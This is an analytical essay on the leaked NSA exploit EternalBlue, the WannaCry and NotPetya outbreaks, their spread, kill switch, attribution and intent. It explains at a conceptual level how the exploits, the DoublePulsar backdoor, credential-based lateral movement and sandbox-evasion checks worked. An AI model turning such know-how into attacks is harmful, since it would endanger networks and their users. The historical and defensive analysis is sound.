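WannaCry very probably would not have broken out in May 2017 if nobody had stolen EternalBlue from the NSA. NotPetya had another way to spread, so it would probably still have done damage, but less. The NSA's hackers had used EternalBlue against chosen targets, and other people later built it into worms.

### How it gets in

Windows computers share files and printers through the Server Message Block (SMB) protocol. EternalBlue exploits a flaw in how Windows handled SMB version 1, which many computers still ran in 2017 although newer versions had replaced it. Badly formed messages could make Windows set aside too little memory for the data it was handling. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory, which let the sender run code on the computer. The sender didn't need a password, according to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017),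 a vulnerability database entry. Nobody at the other end had to click on anything.

EternalBlue was ideal for a worm because it only needed a vulnerable computer that was switched on and reachable. The worm didn't have to wait for a USB stick, as Stuxnet often did, or fool someone reading an email. Windows often has file sharing on by default, and office computers may need to accept SMB connections from one another, so one infected machine could attack the rest of an office even when nobody was there.

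The leaked tools also included DoublePulsar, a backdoor that an attacker could install after breaking in with EternalBlue. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, called it "a loading dock for extra malware" in CyberScoop's *That was fast*. DoublePulsar sits in the computer's memory without writing anything to the disk and runs whatever program someone sends it. Tentler said a smart intruder would remove it after use so that others couldn't use it too.

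### Five years in use

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to former employees in a May 2017 Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One compared it to "fishing with dynamite". At first it crashed so many target computers that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, after the Windows crash screen, and hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for every target. The NSA later made the exploit more stable, so the thieves gained years of debugging as well as knowledge of the flaw.

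Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable. The agency kept using the exploit anyway and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017.

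Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the process had worked up to that point, but he complained that no senior official then told the public how serious this flaw was.

### How the NSA lost it

The Shadow Brokers appeared on 13 August 2016, offering to auction stolen NSA tools and posting a free sample. They did not get the price they wanted, and over the following months they published much of the collection. Investigators and journalists have considered several explanations of how they got it:

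- **An operative's mistake.** Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), a Reuters report, said investigators were focusing on a theory that someone had left tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, where Russian hackers found them. The NSA did not warn the affected manufacturers at the time. It watched for other people using the tools, and saw none. This theory concerned the August 2016 batch, which attacked equipment from companies such as Cisco, not EternalBlue.
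- **Harold Martin's hoard.** Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge quantity of secret files, including tools identical to the leaked ones. Schneier on Security's *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* (2017) noted that he could not be the publisher, since the Shadow Brokers kept posting while he was in prison. Someone could still have obtained the files from him or hacked him.
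- **A developer's home computer.** An NSA software developer took hacking tools home, and Russian hackers copied them from his machine. His arrest dates from 2015.
- **Another insider, or a break-in at the NSA itself.**

According to Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from November 2017, none of the files is newer than 2013, which fits the date of the operative's mistake. But the collection also contains slide presentations and other files that hackers don't use in operations, so tools left on a remote computer can't easily account for all of it. The Shadow Brokers had complete tool kits, which suggests that an insider may have walked out with a thumb drive. Other files seem to have come from different times, so there may have been more than one theft.

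Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still didn't know whether they were dealing with a hack, an insider or both. They strongly suspected Russia.

### From patch to outbreak

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. mnemonic's *Threat Advisory* (2017), a running log kept by a Norwegian security company, records ransomware being distributed with the leaked exploits two days later.

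| Event | Days after the patch | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, 14 April | 31 | 0 |
| First ransomware seen by mnemonic, 16 April | 33 | 2 |
| WannaCry, 12 May | 59 | 28 |
| NotPetya, 27 June | 105 | 74 |

Meanwhile, researchers were scanning the internet for DoublePulsar, which gives a distinctive reply to a certain message. The Register (2017) reported Tentler's preliminary count, and SC Media's *DoublePulsar malware spreading rapidly in the wild following Shadow Brokers dump* compared several later counts. The security-testing firm Below0Day published its own scans in r00t's *DoublePulsar Global Implants*, which also gives a later figure from BinaryEdge, an internet-scanning company.

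| Date, April 2017 | Who counted | Computers with DoublePulsar |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 | Tentler | 15,196 |
| 21 | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 23 | Tentler | about 143,000 |
| 24 | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 | BinaryEdge | more than 344,000 |

Microsoft said it doubted the accuracy of the early reports. On 21 April, BinaryEdge found nearly twice as many infections as Below0Day, but the two firms' growth rates were much closer. Below0Day's count rose by 85 percent in three days, and BinaryEdge's rose by 72 percent in the next three. At those rates, infections would double roughly every three and a half to four days. Although the exact number is uncertain, a great many computers had the backdoor within two weeks of the leak.

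John Matherly, who runs the scanning service Shodan, told CyberScoop that 0.04 percent of two million machines came to about 100,000, but it comes to 800. He presumably meant a fraction of 0.04, or 4 percent, which gives 80,000.

Check Point Research's *BROKERS IN THE SHADOWS* (2017) put the number of computers infected with DoublePulsar before WannaCry at more than 400,000, in about 150 countries. All scans for DoublePulsar miss computers behind a firewall. They also miss infected computers that have been restarted, because DoublePulsar exists only in memory.

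### Would it have happened without the leak?

Skilled programmers could find the flaw by comparing the Windows files in Microsoft's patch with the old ones. They had 31 days to write an exploit before the Shadow Brokers published one. Yet the first large wave of attacks that Check Point's sensors recorded began on 21 April, a week after the exploit was published. This is the best evidence that most attackers lacked a working exploit, not knowledge of the flaw. It isn't conclusive, because somebody might have finished one in May or June without the leak.

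The leak also made the exploit easy to use. It came with FuzzBunch, a program for launching the NSA's exploits at chosen computers, and tutorials circulated on hacking forums the same day. Experts told CyberScoop that most of the DoublePulsar infections were probably the work of amateurs. WannaCry's makers were not amateurs, if the American attribution to North Korea is right, but they had not publicly shown they could write an exploit of this quality.

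Those who play down the leak can point to Conficker, a worm that spread in 2008 through a similar flaw in Windows. Nobody is known to have stolen its exploit from an intelligence agency, so a worm of this kind doesn't require a theft. Such worms seem to be rare, though. Check Point knew of no attack through SMB on that scale between Conficker and WannaCry, even though Microsoft patched other flaws that attackers could exploit over a network in 2009 and 2010. If an outbreak like this happens about once in nine years, the chance of one starting in any particular period of 28 days is

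28 / (9 × 365) ≈ 0.9 percent.

A rate estimated from one earlier case is unreliable. But even if the true rate were five times higher, the chance would be only about 4 percent, so WannaCry's timing is hard to explain as coincidence. A third worm, EternalRocks, which combined seven of the leaked tools, appeared six days after WannaCry.

Installing the patch would have protected the victims from EternalBlue, which is another objection to blaming the NSA. But the outbreak needed both an exploit and a large number of unpatched computers, and removing either would have prevented it. It therefore makes little sense to divide the damage between them, for example by attributing 60 percent to the NSA and 40 percent to careless owners. The patch is also an awkward defence for the NSA, because Microsoft was warned only as a result of the theft. If the thieves had published the exploit without the agency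 noticing, even the most careful owners would have had no protection.

The evidence that the leak caused the damage is much stronger for WannaCry than for NotPetya. In May 2017, mnemonic listed EternalBlue as WannaCry's only confirmed means of spreading. NotPetya could also spread using passwords it collected from infected computers, so it could reach patched machines. Without EternalBlue, it would have had one fewer way into unpatched computers and might not have collected the passwords it needed to spread further. Nobody seems to have measured how many victims it reached only through the exploit.

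WannaCry's makers might eventually have written or bought an exploit of their own. The delay would have given people more time to install the patch, but perhaps too few would have done so. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) reports that between one million and 1.7 million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable to the leaked exploits in May 2019, even though two worldwide outbreaks had given their owners good reason to install the patch. Without those outbreaks, people would probably have been slower still, and a worm built without the NSA's exploit could have infected many computers in 2018.

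The leak made the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 possible, though it may only have hastened an outbreak that was coming anyway. The leak probably also helped NotPetya, an attack that was already possible, spread faster and more widely.

### A group that had the tools earlier

It was possible to get these tools without stealing them. In 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that the Chinese spying group Buckeye, also called APT3, had been using a variant of DoublePulsar since at least 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar. The group's first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium.

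Buckeye did not have EternalBlue. Its exploit used a different SMB flaw, which the NSA tools EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also exploited. Microsoft fixed that flaw in the same March 2017 update. To make its exploit work, Buckeye added a zero-day of its own, which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019.

Lechtik and Grossman (2019), in *UPSynergy*, concluded that the group had rebuilt the exploit by studying recorded network traffic, probably from an NSA attack on a Chinese computer that the group was monitoring. They had two main reasons:

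1. The code contained fixed values where a program would normally generate new ones for each connection, as if someone had copied them from a recording.
2. With the NSA's own exploit in hand, the group would not have needed to find another zero-day.

The same thing seems to have happened with another tool. Check Point's *Jian* describes how a second Chinese group, APT31, cloned an NSA-linked exploit in 2014 and was using it by 2015. In that case the researchers found evidence that the group had worked from a copy of the program. The exploit gives an intruder already on a Windows computer full control of it. It came to light after a security team at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin reported it to Microsoft.

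The Buckeye case weakens the claim that NSA tools were safe until the Shadow Brokers leaked them, and shows that a capable spying service could recreate one without a leak. But it doesn't show that the leak was unimportant in 2017. Symantec found that Buckeye had used its exploit against organisations in a handful of places, apparently to steal information. A group like that has good reason to keep such a tool to itself, because an outbreak would lead Microsoft to the flaw. When the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's version, people with no such reason for restraint got it too.

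### What criminals did with it afterwards

After the 2017 outbreaks, criminals used EternalBlue less conspicuously. Kulkarni and colleagues found it in programs such as Adylkuzz and WannaMine, which spread to other people's computers and use their processors to mine cryptocurrency. Detections rose steeply and were still rising in 2018.

Attempted attacks using EternalBlue reached a record in early 2019, when the security company ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands a day, according to SC Media's *Attempted cyberattacks using EternalBlue exploit soar in recent months*. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found that WannaCry alone accounted for more ransomware detections that year than all other families combined. These figures count attempts rather than victims. A single computer that is still infected can attack thousands of others, and security software records each attempt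 it blocks.

The exploit's role in the May 2019 ransomware attack that froze thousands of the city of Baltimore's computers is disputed. Perlroth and Shane reported in The New York Times (*In Baltimore and Beyond, a Stolen NSA Tool Wreaks Havoc*, 2019) that a key component of the malware came from the NSA, citing security experts briefed on the case. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, replied that the NSA had told him it had no evidence that EternalBlue played a role. Joe Stewart, a malware analyst, examined a sample of the ransomware and found no trace of the exploit. His finding doesn't quite refute the report, because intruders can use one tool to move through a network and another to lock its files, but it leaves the claim resting on unnamed experts. In any case, the patch for EternalBlue was more than two years old by then.

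It is hard to say how many computers remain vulnerable, because the published figures measure different things:

- In July 2017, a free scanner called Eternal Blues had found more than 50,000 vulnerable machines, or one in nine of those it checked, according to Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*. People chose to run it on their own networks, so this was not a random sample.
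- In 2018, about 2.3 million devices exposed the old version of SMB to the internet, a researcher at Juniper Networks told SecurityWeek. Some of them would have had the patch.
- In early 2021, 67 percent of the companies in one security firm's data were running the old version on more than ten devices, as ITPro's *Over two-thirds of companies still run software with WannaCry flaw* reported. Despite the headline, running the old version does not mean that a device lacks the patch.

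The US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in February 2022, nearly five years after the patch. By April 2026, Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* described the flaw as a danger mainly to organisations with old equipment that is expensive to replace, such as medical devices running outdated versions of Windows.

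## Whether WannaCry was launched or got loose from a test

WannaCry's makers wrote it to attack random addresses across the internet, so its worldwide spread was part of the design. It is less clear whether they meant to release it on 12 May 2017, and some analysts think it escaped during testing. A hurried launch seems somewhat more likely, but most of the evidence fits either explanation.

### The outbreak hour by hour

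*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), the FBI affidavit supporting the first American charges, describes how an infected computer searched for other computers to infect. It read its network settings to find the range of local addresses and tried each one. It also tried random addresses on the internet, and when one responded, it tried the neighbouring addresses.

Each new copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a web address, a long string of gibberish that nobody had registered. It exited if it got an answer; otherwise, it installed itself, began spreading and encrypted the computer's files.

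Several people recorded parts of the day. The times below are in UTC, one hour behind British summer time.

- 07:24: Cisco Talos, a security research group, dates the first request for the web address to this minute. In Pyongyang it was just before four on a Friday afternoon.
- Shortly before 09:00: Cisco's decoy computers began to receive more scans than usual.
- About 11:00: people on Twitter reported attacks on Spanish companies, including Telefónica, according to Recorded Future's *What Is WannaCry?*.
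- About 13:30: Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who was supposed to be on holiday, came home from lunch to reports of ransomware at hospitals across the country. He described his day in a blog post, MalwareTech (2017), in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*.
- About 14:00, or 15:03: Hutchins ran a copy of the worm, saw the request and registered the address. The earlier time comes from his employer's chief executive, Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, and the later one from Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*.
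- Shortly after 17:00: requests for the address peaked.

The worm may have started earlier. Kaspersky thought, from network logs, that it might have begun to spread on 11 May, according to Bizcommunity.

If it started on one computer at 07:24 and had infected 230,000 by 15:03, the average doubling time was

459 minutes / log₂(230,000) ≈ 26 minutes.

That is a little faster than Code Red and far slower than Slammer. The number of victims hardly affects the estimate. Neino told Congress that one to two million systems may have been affected before the worm stopped, which would make the doubling time 22 or 23 minutes. The number of computers it started on matters more. If the makers had released it on 1,000 machines at once, each doubling would have taken nearly an hour.

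Hutchins had registered the address to count infections, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. For a few hours he didn't know that he had stopped the worm. A colleague who read the code told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins then ran the worm with the address reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address and ran it again, it encrypted his test files.

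Registering the kill-switch domain did not disinfect any computers. Those already infected could keep scanning for up to 24 hours, or until someone restarted them, but the new copies of the worm they installed got a response from the domain and exited. That explains why requests to the domain peaked after the worm had supposedly stopped.

The protection also had gaps. The worm could not use a proxy, an intermediary that many companies use for web traffic, so the registration did not help computers that depended on one. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a review of the first two weeks by Hutchins's employer, adds that some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the address, putting their users at risk. Attackers also flooded the address's servers with traffic. If those servers had failed, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting files again.

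### Why the worm checked an address

The makers may have wanted to be able to stop the worm by registering the address if it spread out of control, but anyone else who noticed the address could register it too. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, pointed out that researchers routinely register such addresses, so someone was bound to do it quickly.

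Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to hide from analysts. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, a closed test system that may answer every web request, even to addresses that don't exist. A program that gets an answer from an unregistered address is therefore probably in a sandbox, and it can be written to exit before anyone sees what it does. The criminal program Necurs does this with five random addresses. WannaCry's makers used a single fixed one, so once Hutchins registered it, every new copy that reached it exited as if it were in a sandbox. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers this the likelier explanation. Grooten rejects it because there are much better ways to detect a sandbox.

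Both of Grooten's objections are weaker if the makers hadn't finished WannaCry, because the check could then be a rough draft of either a kill switch or a sandbox test. Cisco Talos noticed that the address looks almost hand-typed, mostly from the top two rows of a keyboard's letters, as a programmer might fill in a placeholder.

A crude kill switch would also have been good enough in a laboratory. Programmers who control their test network can make any address respond, so they could have stopped the worm there at any time. Nobody has shown that WannaCry's makers used the kill switch this way.

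### The argument that it escaped

Jake Williams, founder of the security company Rendition Infosec, said he was "100 percent sure" that WannaCry's makers hadn't intended to release this version. His main evidence, in Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, is that the kill switch accepted an answer from anybody. He would have expected a finished one to send a challenge that only someone with a secret key could answer. North Korean programmers knew how to build such a check, because they had used cryptographic checks of this kind to protect their control servers. Williams thinks the worm probably jumped from an unpatched test machine to the internet.

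He is too certain, because people often release software without features they know how to build. His argument also assumes that the check was a kill switch. If Hutchins is right that it was a sandbox test, it needed no authentication, and the lack of authentication isn't evidence either way about whether the worm was ready.

Williams's other evidence is the ransom collection, which he called "amateur hour". Ransomware normally gives each victim, or each small group of victims, a separate Bitcoin address so the criminals can see who has paid. WannaCry used three addresses for all its victims. It had no automatic way to match a payment to a victim's decryption key, and the few people who reportedly recovered their files had to contact the attackers with proof of payment. By early August 2017, about 330 victims had paid a little over $140,000 in total, according to Shields. That is roughly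 one payer for every 700 infected computers. Shields attributes an $81 million theft from Bangladesh's central bank to the same hackers.

In May 2017, Recorded Future suggested a different accident, in which criminals had planned a few targeted attacks that went "horribly wrong". It cited the small number of Bitcoin addresses and noted that nobody had touched the money. On 3 August, however, someone moved the money out and converted it to Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

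According to SecurityWeek's *WannaCry Ransomware Creators Make Rookie Mistake*, Symantec found that WannaCry was supposed to use a separate Bitcoin address for each victim, but a timing error made it use the same three addresses instead. The attackers soon released a corrected version, so Symantec concluded that they mainly wanted money.

The correction is the best evidence against a pure accident, because programmers who had accidentally released an unfinished worm would have had good reason to keep quiet. They may, however, have decided to profit from the mistake. The bug suggests that they had done little testing, though the program was careful in other respects. An analysis quoted by CircleID (2017) praised its handling of encryption keys and found it odd that the same programmers had left out an identifier for each victim.

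The small ransom total is weak evidence of what the makers intended, because Hutchins stopped most of the encryption within eight hours and experts warned victims that paying was unlikely to get their files back.

### Three months of earlier attacks

Symantec found that attackers had used earlier versions of WannaCry before the May 2017 outbreak. On 10 February, one version infected more than 100 computers at a single organisation within two minutes. From 27 March, the attackers used another version against at least five more organisations. Both versions spread with stolen passwords, and only inside networks that the attackers had already entered.

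Symantec reconstructed one of the spring attacks. The intruders stole passwords, left for three days, came back to scan the network, and left again for two days. They then copied the ransomware to the computer under a name that Windows wouldn't run, and renamed it when they were ready. Symantec thought this was probably a precaution against starting it too early. The group evidently knew of this risk, which makes a careless test less likely, though still possible.

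The earlier attacks also weaken Williams's description of WannaCry as "version 0.0", because the part that encrypted files had already worked on real victims. The worm that spread the infection was new, and so presumably was the address check, since it comes at the start of the worm's code.

Shields's affidavit suggests that the makers built the worm very quickly. On 9 May, the security company RiskSense published a reconstruction of EternalBlue so that companies could test their defences. The British company BAE Systems concluded that WannaCry's makers had probably copied part of this code, which would leave at most three days between its publication and the outbreak. Someone using a North Korean internet address had visited a RiskSense analyst's blog about the exploit on 23 and 26 April, and returned on 10, 11 and 12 May. The makers also seem to have reused their old ransom note, since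 the file records 156 minutes of editing for the spring version and four for the May version.

Three days is very little time to test a worm, and a hurried test could easily have gone wrong. But the makers also had a reason to launch without much testing, because more people were installing Microsoft's patch every day. The day of the outbreak is slightly better evidence for an accident. SecurityWeek noted that it came just before a weekend, when many vulnerable computers were off. Monday would have been a better day to launch, unless the makers cared more about striking while security staff were at home.

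### The grounds for blaming North Korea

On 15 May Neel Mehta, a researcher at Google, pointed out that the February version shared code with Contopee, a program that hackers had used against banks. The researcher Matt Suiche explained the match that day in a blog post, *WannaCry*. Symantec had already linked Contopee to the Lazarus group, which it blamed for the 2014 attack on Sony. The shared code disguises a program's messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic, and both programs choose from the same list of 75 encryption methods. Kryptos Logic thought the code was too specialised for the match to be a coincidence, but simple enough for an outsider to copy.

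A week later, Symantec reported that it had found three Lazarus programs on the February victim's network, and that WannaCry's spring attackers had used some of the same servers as Lazarus. It still thought the attacks looked more like cybercrime than a state campaign, and declined to blame a country. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Claims Further Lazarus Links but Critics Disagree* reported that critics called even the link to Lazarus premature. Healthcare IT News' *Symantec cites links between WannaCry ransomware and Lazurus* reported that the think tank ICIT called Symantec's report a "distraction".

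North Korea's hackers also steal money for the state, which weakens Symantec's point about cybercrime. But officials took months to become confident that North Korea was responsible. In June the NSA had only "moderate confidence". Ciaran Martin, who led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre at the time, recalled in *Cyber-weapons are called viruses for a reason* (2020) that "for a long time" they had not known for sure.

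The strongest public case is in the 2018 complaint, where Shields first argues that the same people wrote all three versions of WannaCry, since the source code of the earlier ones was not public, the passwords inside the programs followed a pattern, and whoever moved the ransom money used the same uncommon browser version for both the spring and May payments. Shields then connects the earlier versions to Lazarus through shared code and servers.

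Some of the clues would be easy to fake, such as the Korean fonts on the computer where someone wrote the ransom notes, but the account records would be harder to fake. The FBI obtained about 100 search warrants covering about 1,000 email and social media accounts. The North Korean internet address from which someone read the exploit blog had also been used to access a server used in the Sony attack and accounts involved in the bank thefts. An impostor would have needed to control that address for more than a year. The complaint charges one programmer, Park Jin Hyok, but attributes WannaCry to the group rather than to him individually.

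### The copies that kept spreading

Within two days of the outbreak, altered copies were circulating. Their makers had edited the finished program without using its source code, so they probably weren't the people who wrote the original. Some copies contained a new web address, which researchers quickly registered. Suiche reported in another *WannaCry* post on msuiche that one registration had stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes another copy, stopped on 15 May, that was producing about one request a second.

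Others removed the kill switch check. Mackenzie examined the WannaCry files still circulating in the last three months of 2018, when Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempted infections. There were 12,481 different files in these attempts, and the original worm appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 percent of the attempts. All of them bypassed the kill switch and contained a damaged archive that kept the encryption program from unpacking properly. None of the samples he ran encrypted anything.

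This combination survived because owners soon notice a worm that locks their files, whereas one with a broken payload can go on spreading for years. The most common file, which accounted for 29 percent of the attempts, was identical to one that someone had uploaded to a virus-scanning website on 14 May 2017. Mackenzie adds that a working copy of WannaCry skips computers that already have a broken one, which gives their owners some accidental protection. Kryptos Logic read the code differently and thought the worm attacked vulnerable computers whether or not they were already infected.

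The original had not died out either. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a year-end review, reported about 900 million requests to the kill-switch address by December. Some came from computers that the worm infected after people had installed old copies of Windows but before they could install the patch. In June 2019 alone, the address stopped the worm from activating about 60 million times, according to one of the researchers who ran it.

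Sophos blocked another 4.3 million attempts in August 2019, though part of the increase may come from a change in the number of customers sending reports. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for 2025 or 2026.

The authentication that Williams expected would have kept Hutchins from stopping the original worm, but copycats could still have deleted the check.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a record of the first infected computers. WannaCry installed the same file everywhere, so its copies, unlike Stuxnet's, don't show the route they took. SANS Internet Storm Center could not tell how the outbreak started. There were reports of infected emails, but nobody had published one. If the worm appeared at several unrelated organisations within minutes, somebody probably launched it. If every infection led back to one computer that the programmers used for development,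 it probably got loose from a test, as Williams suggested.

Microsoft may have some relevant information, because a failed EternalBlue attack can crash a computer and Windows can send Microsoft a report of the crash. Kryptos Logic speculated that such reports had helped the US government identify the attackers.

Requests for the web address before 12 May would also help answer the question, because every copy of WannaCry contacts that address when it starts. A few requests from a single network in the preceding days would suggest that the makers were testing on a machine connected to the internet. Cisco saw none before 07:24 on the day of the outbreak, but it sees only part of the world's traffic.

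The makers' own messages could settle whether they released WannaCry deliberately. Shields had access to many of the group's accounts, but he quotes no discussion of the release in his description of WannaCry. Records of when the group began answering victims would be almost as useful. If someone was ready to handle payments and unlock files that Friday, the makers were expecting victims to pay.

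## Whether NotPetya's makers meant to hit the world

NotPetya's makers most likely aimed it at Ukraine, knew it would also hit foreign companies with offices there, and launched it without trying to spare them. They are less likely to have set out to disrupt a Danish company's cranes around the world. How far the worm spread inside large companies may have surprised them, although they had good reason to expect it.

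### The poisoned updates

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that Ukrainian companies use to send tax information to the government. About 80 percent of the country's businesses had it, according to *The MeDoc Connection*, Cisco Talos' account of what investigators found on the developer's servers. M.E.Doc was one of only two such programs the government had approved for companies that work with it, Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp note in a case study for a European database of cyber incidents.

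The attackers got in through the program's automatic updates:

1. They added a backdoor to at least three updates in 2017, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) concluded that they probably had M.E.Doc's source code, because they had worked the backdoor into one of its legitimate files.
2. On each computer, the backdoor collected email passwords and the official registration number of every company whose accounts the program handled. It sent them to M.E.Doc's own update server, hidden in the program's routine checks for new versions.
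3. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, somebody used a stolen administrator's password to redirect those checks to a server in France. From about 09:12 UTC, that server told the backdoors to run NotPetya.
4. At about 12:31 the attackers restored the original settings. Somebody wiped the French server that evening.

### How it chose the next computer

Once it was running on one computer, NotPetya tried to reach the others on the same network. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes how:

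1. An ordinary PC tried the other addresses in its own block, of which there are usually about 250. A server that hands out addresses keeps a list of a company's machines, so on such a server NotPetya asked for every block and every computer in it.
2. It searched the computer's memory for the passwords of people who were logged in, and took others that Windows had saved.
3. It used those passwords to copy itself to the other machines. It started the copies with PsExec or WMI, tools that administrators use to run programs remotely.
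4. It also carried EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, EternalRomance, for computers without the March patch.

In lab tests, Igal Gofman of Microsoft found that the worm used the exploits only when the other steps had failed. It also tried the logins of only two users, the one whose account it was running under and the last one in memory. If either was an administrator, that login could be enough to infect the whole network.

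Each copy had up to an hour to spread. Then it restarted the computer and encrypted the disk while the screen showed a fake disk check. A note demanded $300 in Bitcoin and gave the victim an identification number. The worm had generated this number at random, so the attackers could not have used it to find a key. According to ESET (2017), the key also contained characters that the ransom screen would not accept.

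Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* (2018) found that, in the outbreaks the company investigated, NotPetya spread mostly through stolen logins rather than exploits, probably because so many organisations had installed the patch for those exploits after WannaCry. One organisation had patched 97 percent of its computers, and NotPetya still spread throughout its network.

NotPetya left Ukraine through private links, mostly virtual private networks (VPNs), which join distant offices into one network. ESET's investigation found that the affected companies abroad had such links to branches or business partners in Ukraine. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not try random internet addresses, and Cisco Talos (2017) found no component for scanning outside the network.

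Microsoft closed one of these routes by cutting all of Ukraine off from its network. ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks* reports that the company did so after its security chief, Bret Arsenault, learned at 4:13 that morning that a supplier's device in Ukraine was infected. If he meant Seattle time, he learned this two hours after the attack began.

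### One office at Maersk

For the shipping company Maersk, a single server in its Ukrainian office was enough. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from published accounts:

- 22 June: the server installed the poisoned update.
- 26 June: an administrator logged in to the server.
- 27 June, shortly after 09:00 UTC: NotPetya took the administrator's login and spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes.
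- 10:21 UTC: Maersk's computer systems had stopped working worldwide.
- 30 June: staff and an outside security company worked out how the malware operated.
- 10 July: Maersk had its global applications running again. Restoring everything took several more weeks.

The administrator's visit was bad luck, because NotPetya could use only logins that were still in memory. Cranes and the gates that scan arriving containers had problems at 17 port terminals. Maersk went back to manual work and replaced 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers.

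If the worm started on one server and reached all 49,000 computers in seven minutes, the number of infected machines doubled every

420 seconds / log₂(49,000) ≈ 27 seconds.

That is about a third of Slammer's speed, achieved without scanning the internet. A worm confined to local networks quickly runs out of computers to infect in a dental clinic, but a multinational's local network may stretch across the world.

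Maersk's losses also cast doubt on the figures often used to argue that the attack was aimed at Ukraine. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 affected machines, more than 70 percent of them in Ukraine, and Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an ESET figure that puts 80 percent of the damage there. But Maersk alone replaced more than twice as many computers as Microsoft counted. If it replaced them because they were infected, either the worldwide total was above 160,000 or Ukraine's share was below 70 percent. Security companies see mainly their own customers' machines, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to the makers' aim.

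### The case that they meant it

Roel Schouwenberg, the researcher who had guessed at the reasons for Stuxnet's spread in 2010, made the fullest argument that NotPetya's makers meant to hit targets outside Ukraine, in an article for Vice. He argued that the attackers were skilled, knew Ukraine well and had been inside M.E.Doc's systems for months, so they would have known that foreign firms used the program. He saw no evidence that they had tried to limit the attack to Ukrainian firms.

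The registration numbers strengthen this argument. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has one, including the local branches of foreign companies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 identified organisations that had downloaded a poisoned update by looking up their numbers on a website, run from the update server, that showed the company's name. On the day of the attack, each backdoor sent registration numbers with its request for commands. The server in France could therefore have withheld NotPetya from any company the officers wanted to spare, but nobody has reported any sign that it did.

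Such a filter would not have kept the worm inside Ukraine, because a Ukrainian supplier could still have passed it abroad through a private link. But the officers apparently did not use this easy way to protect the foreign firms they could see.

Schouwenberg also suggests that the attack may have been a form of economic sanction against companies that did business in Ukraine. He suspects that the GRU included EternalBlue so that people would blame the NSA. Much of the press did, but that is weak evidence that the GRU planned it. The exploit also served as a fallback when passwords failed. Schouwenberg concedes that nobody can prove the motive without the GRU's plan for the mission.

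### The case that it got out of hand

Three days after the attack, ESET wrote that NotPetya's makers had apparently underestimated how far it could spread. The evidence ESET gave next, a backdoor on M.E.Doc's server, is about how they delivered the worm and doesn't show how far they expected it to spread. There are better arguments for ESET's view.

Two facts suggest that NotPetya's makers did not mean to hit the world. The worm did not spread over the open internet, where it could have reached many more victims. It also hit Russian companies, including Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer, which a Russian military unit would hardly have chosen as a target.

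The makers' previous attack may also have misled them. On 18 May somebody used the M.E.Doc backdoor to release XData, ransomware that spread inside company networks with stolen passwords and PsExec, as NotPetya later did. It reached few victims, mostly in Ukraine. ESET attributes this to a clean M.E.Doc update released the day before, which removed the backdoor from most customers' computers before the attackers could use it. ESET thought XData might have been a test. If so, its results greatly understated how far this kind of worm could spread.

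However, the group knew from experience that an intrusion can spread between organisations through private links. In October 2016, according to the indictment, it broke into Ukraine's State Treasury and used a dedicated connection to enter the Ministry of Finance. ESET found that early in 2017 the group broke into a Ukrainian software company and used VPN links to enter several banks and other financial firms. Pavel Frolov, one of the accused officers, allegedly worked on both the malware for the Treasury attack and NotPetya. The group is therefore very unlikely to have overlooked such links, though it may have misjudged how many there were.

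The Russian victims are also weaker evidence than they seem that the worm spread out of control. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) describes M.E.Doc as popular in Russia as well as Ukraine, so some of those companies may have received NotPetya directly from the update server, through careless delivery rather than the worm's own spread.

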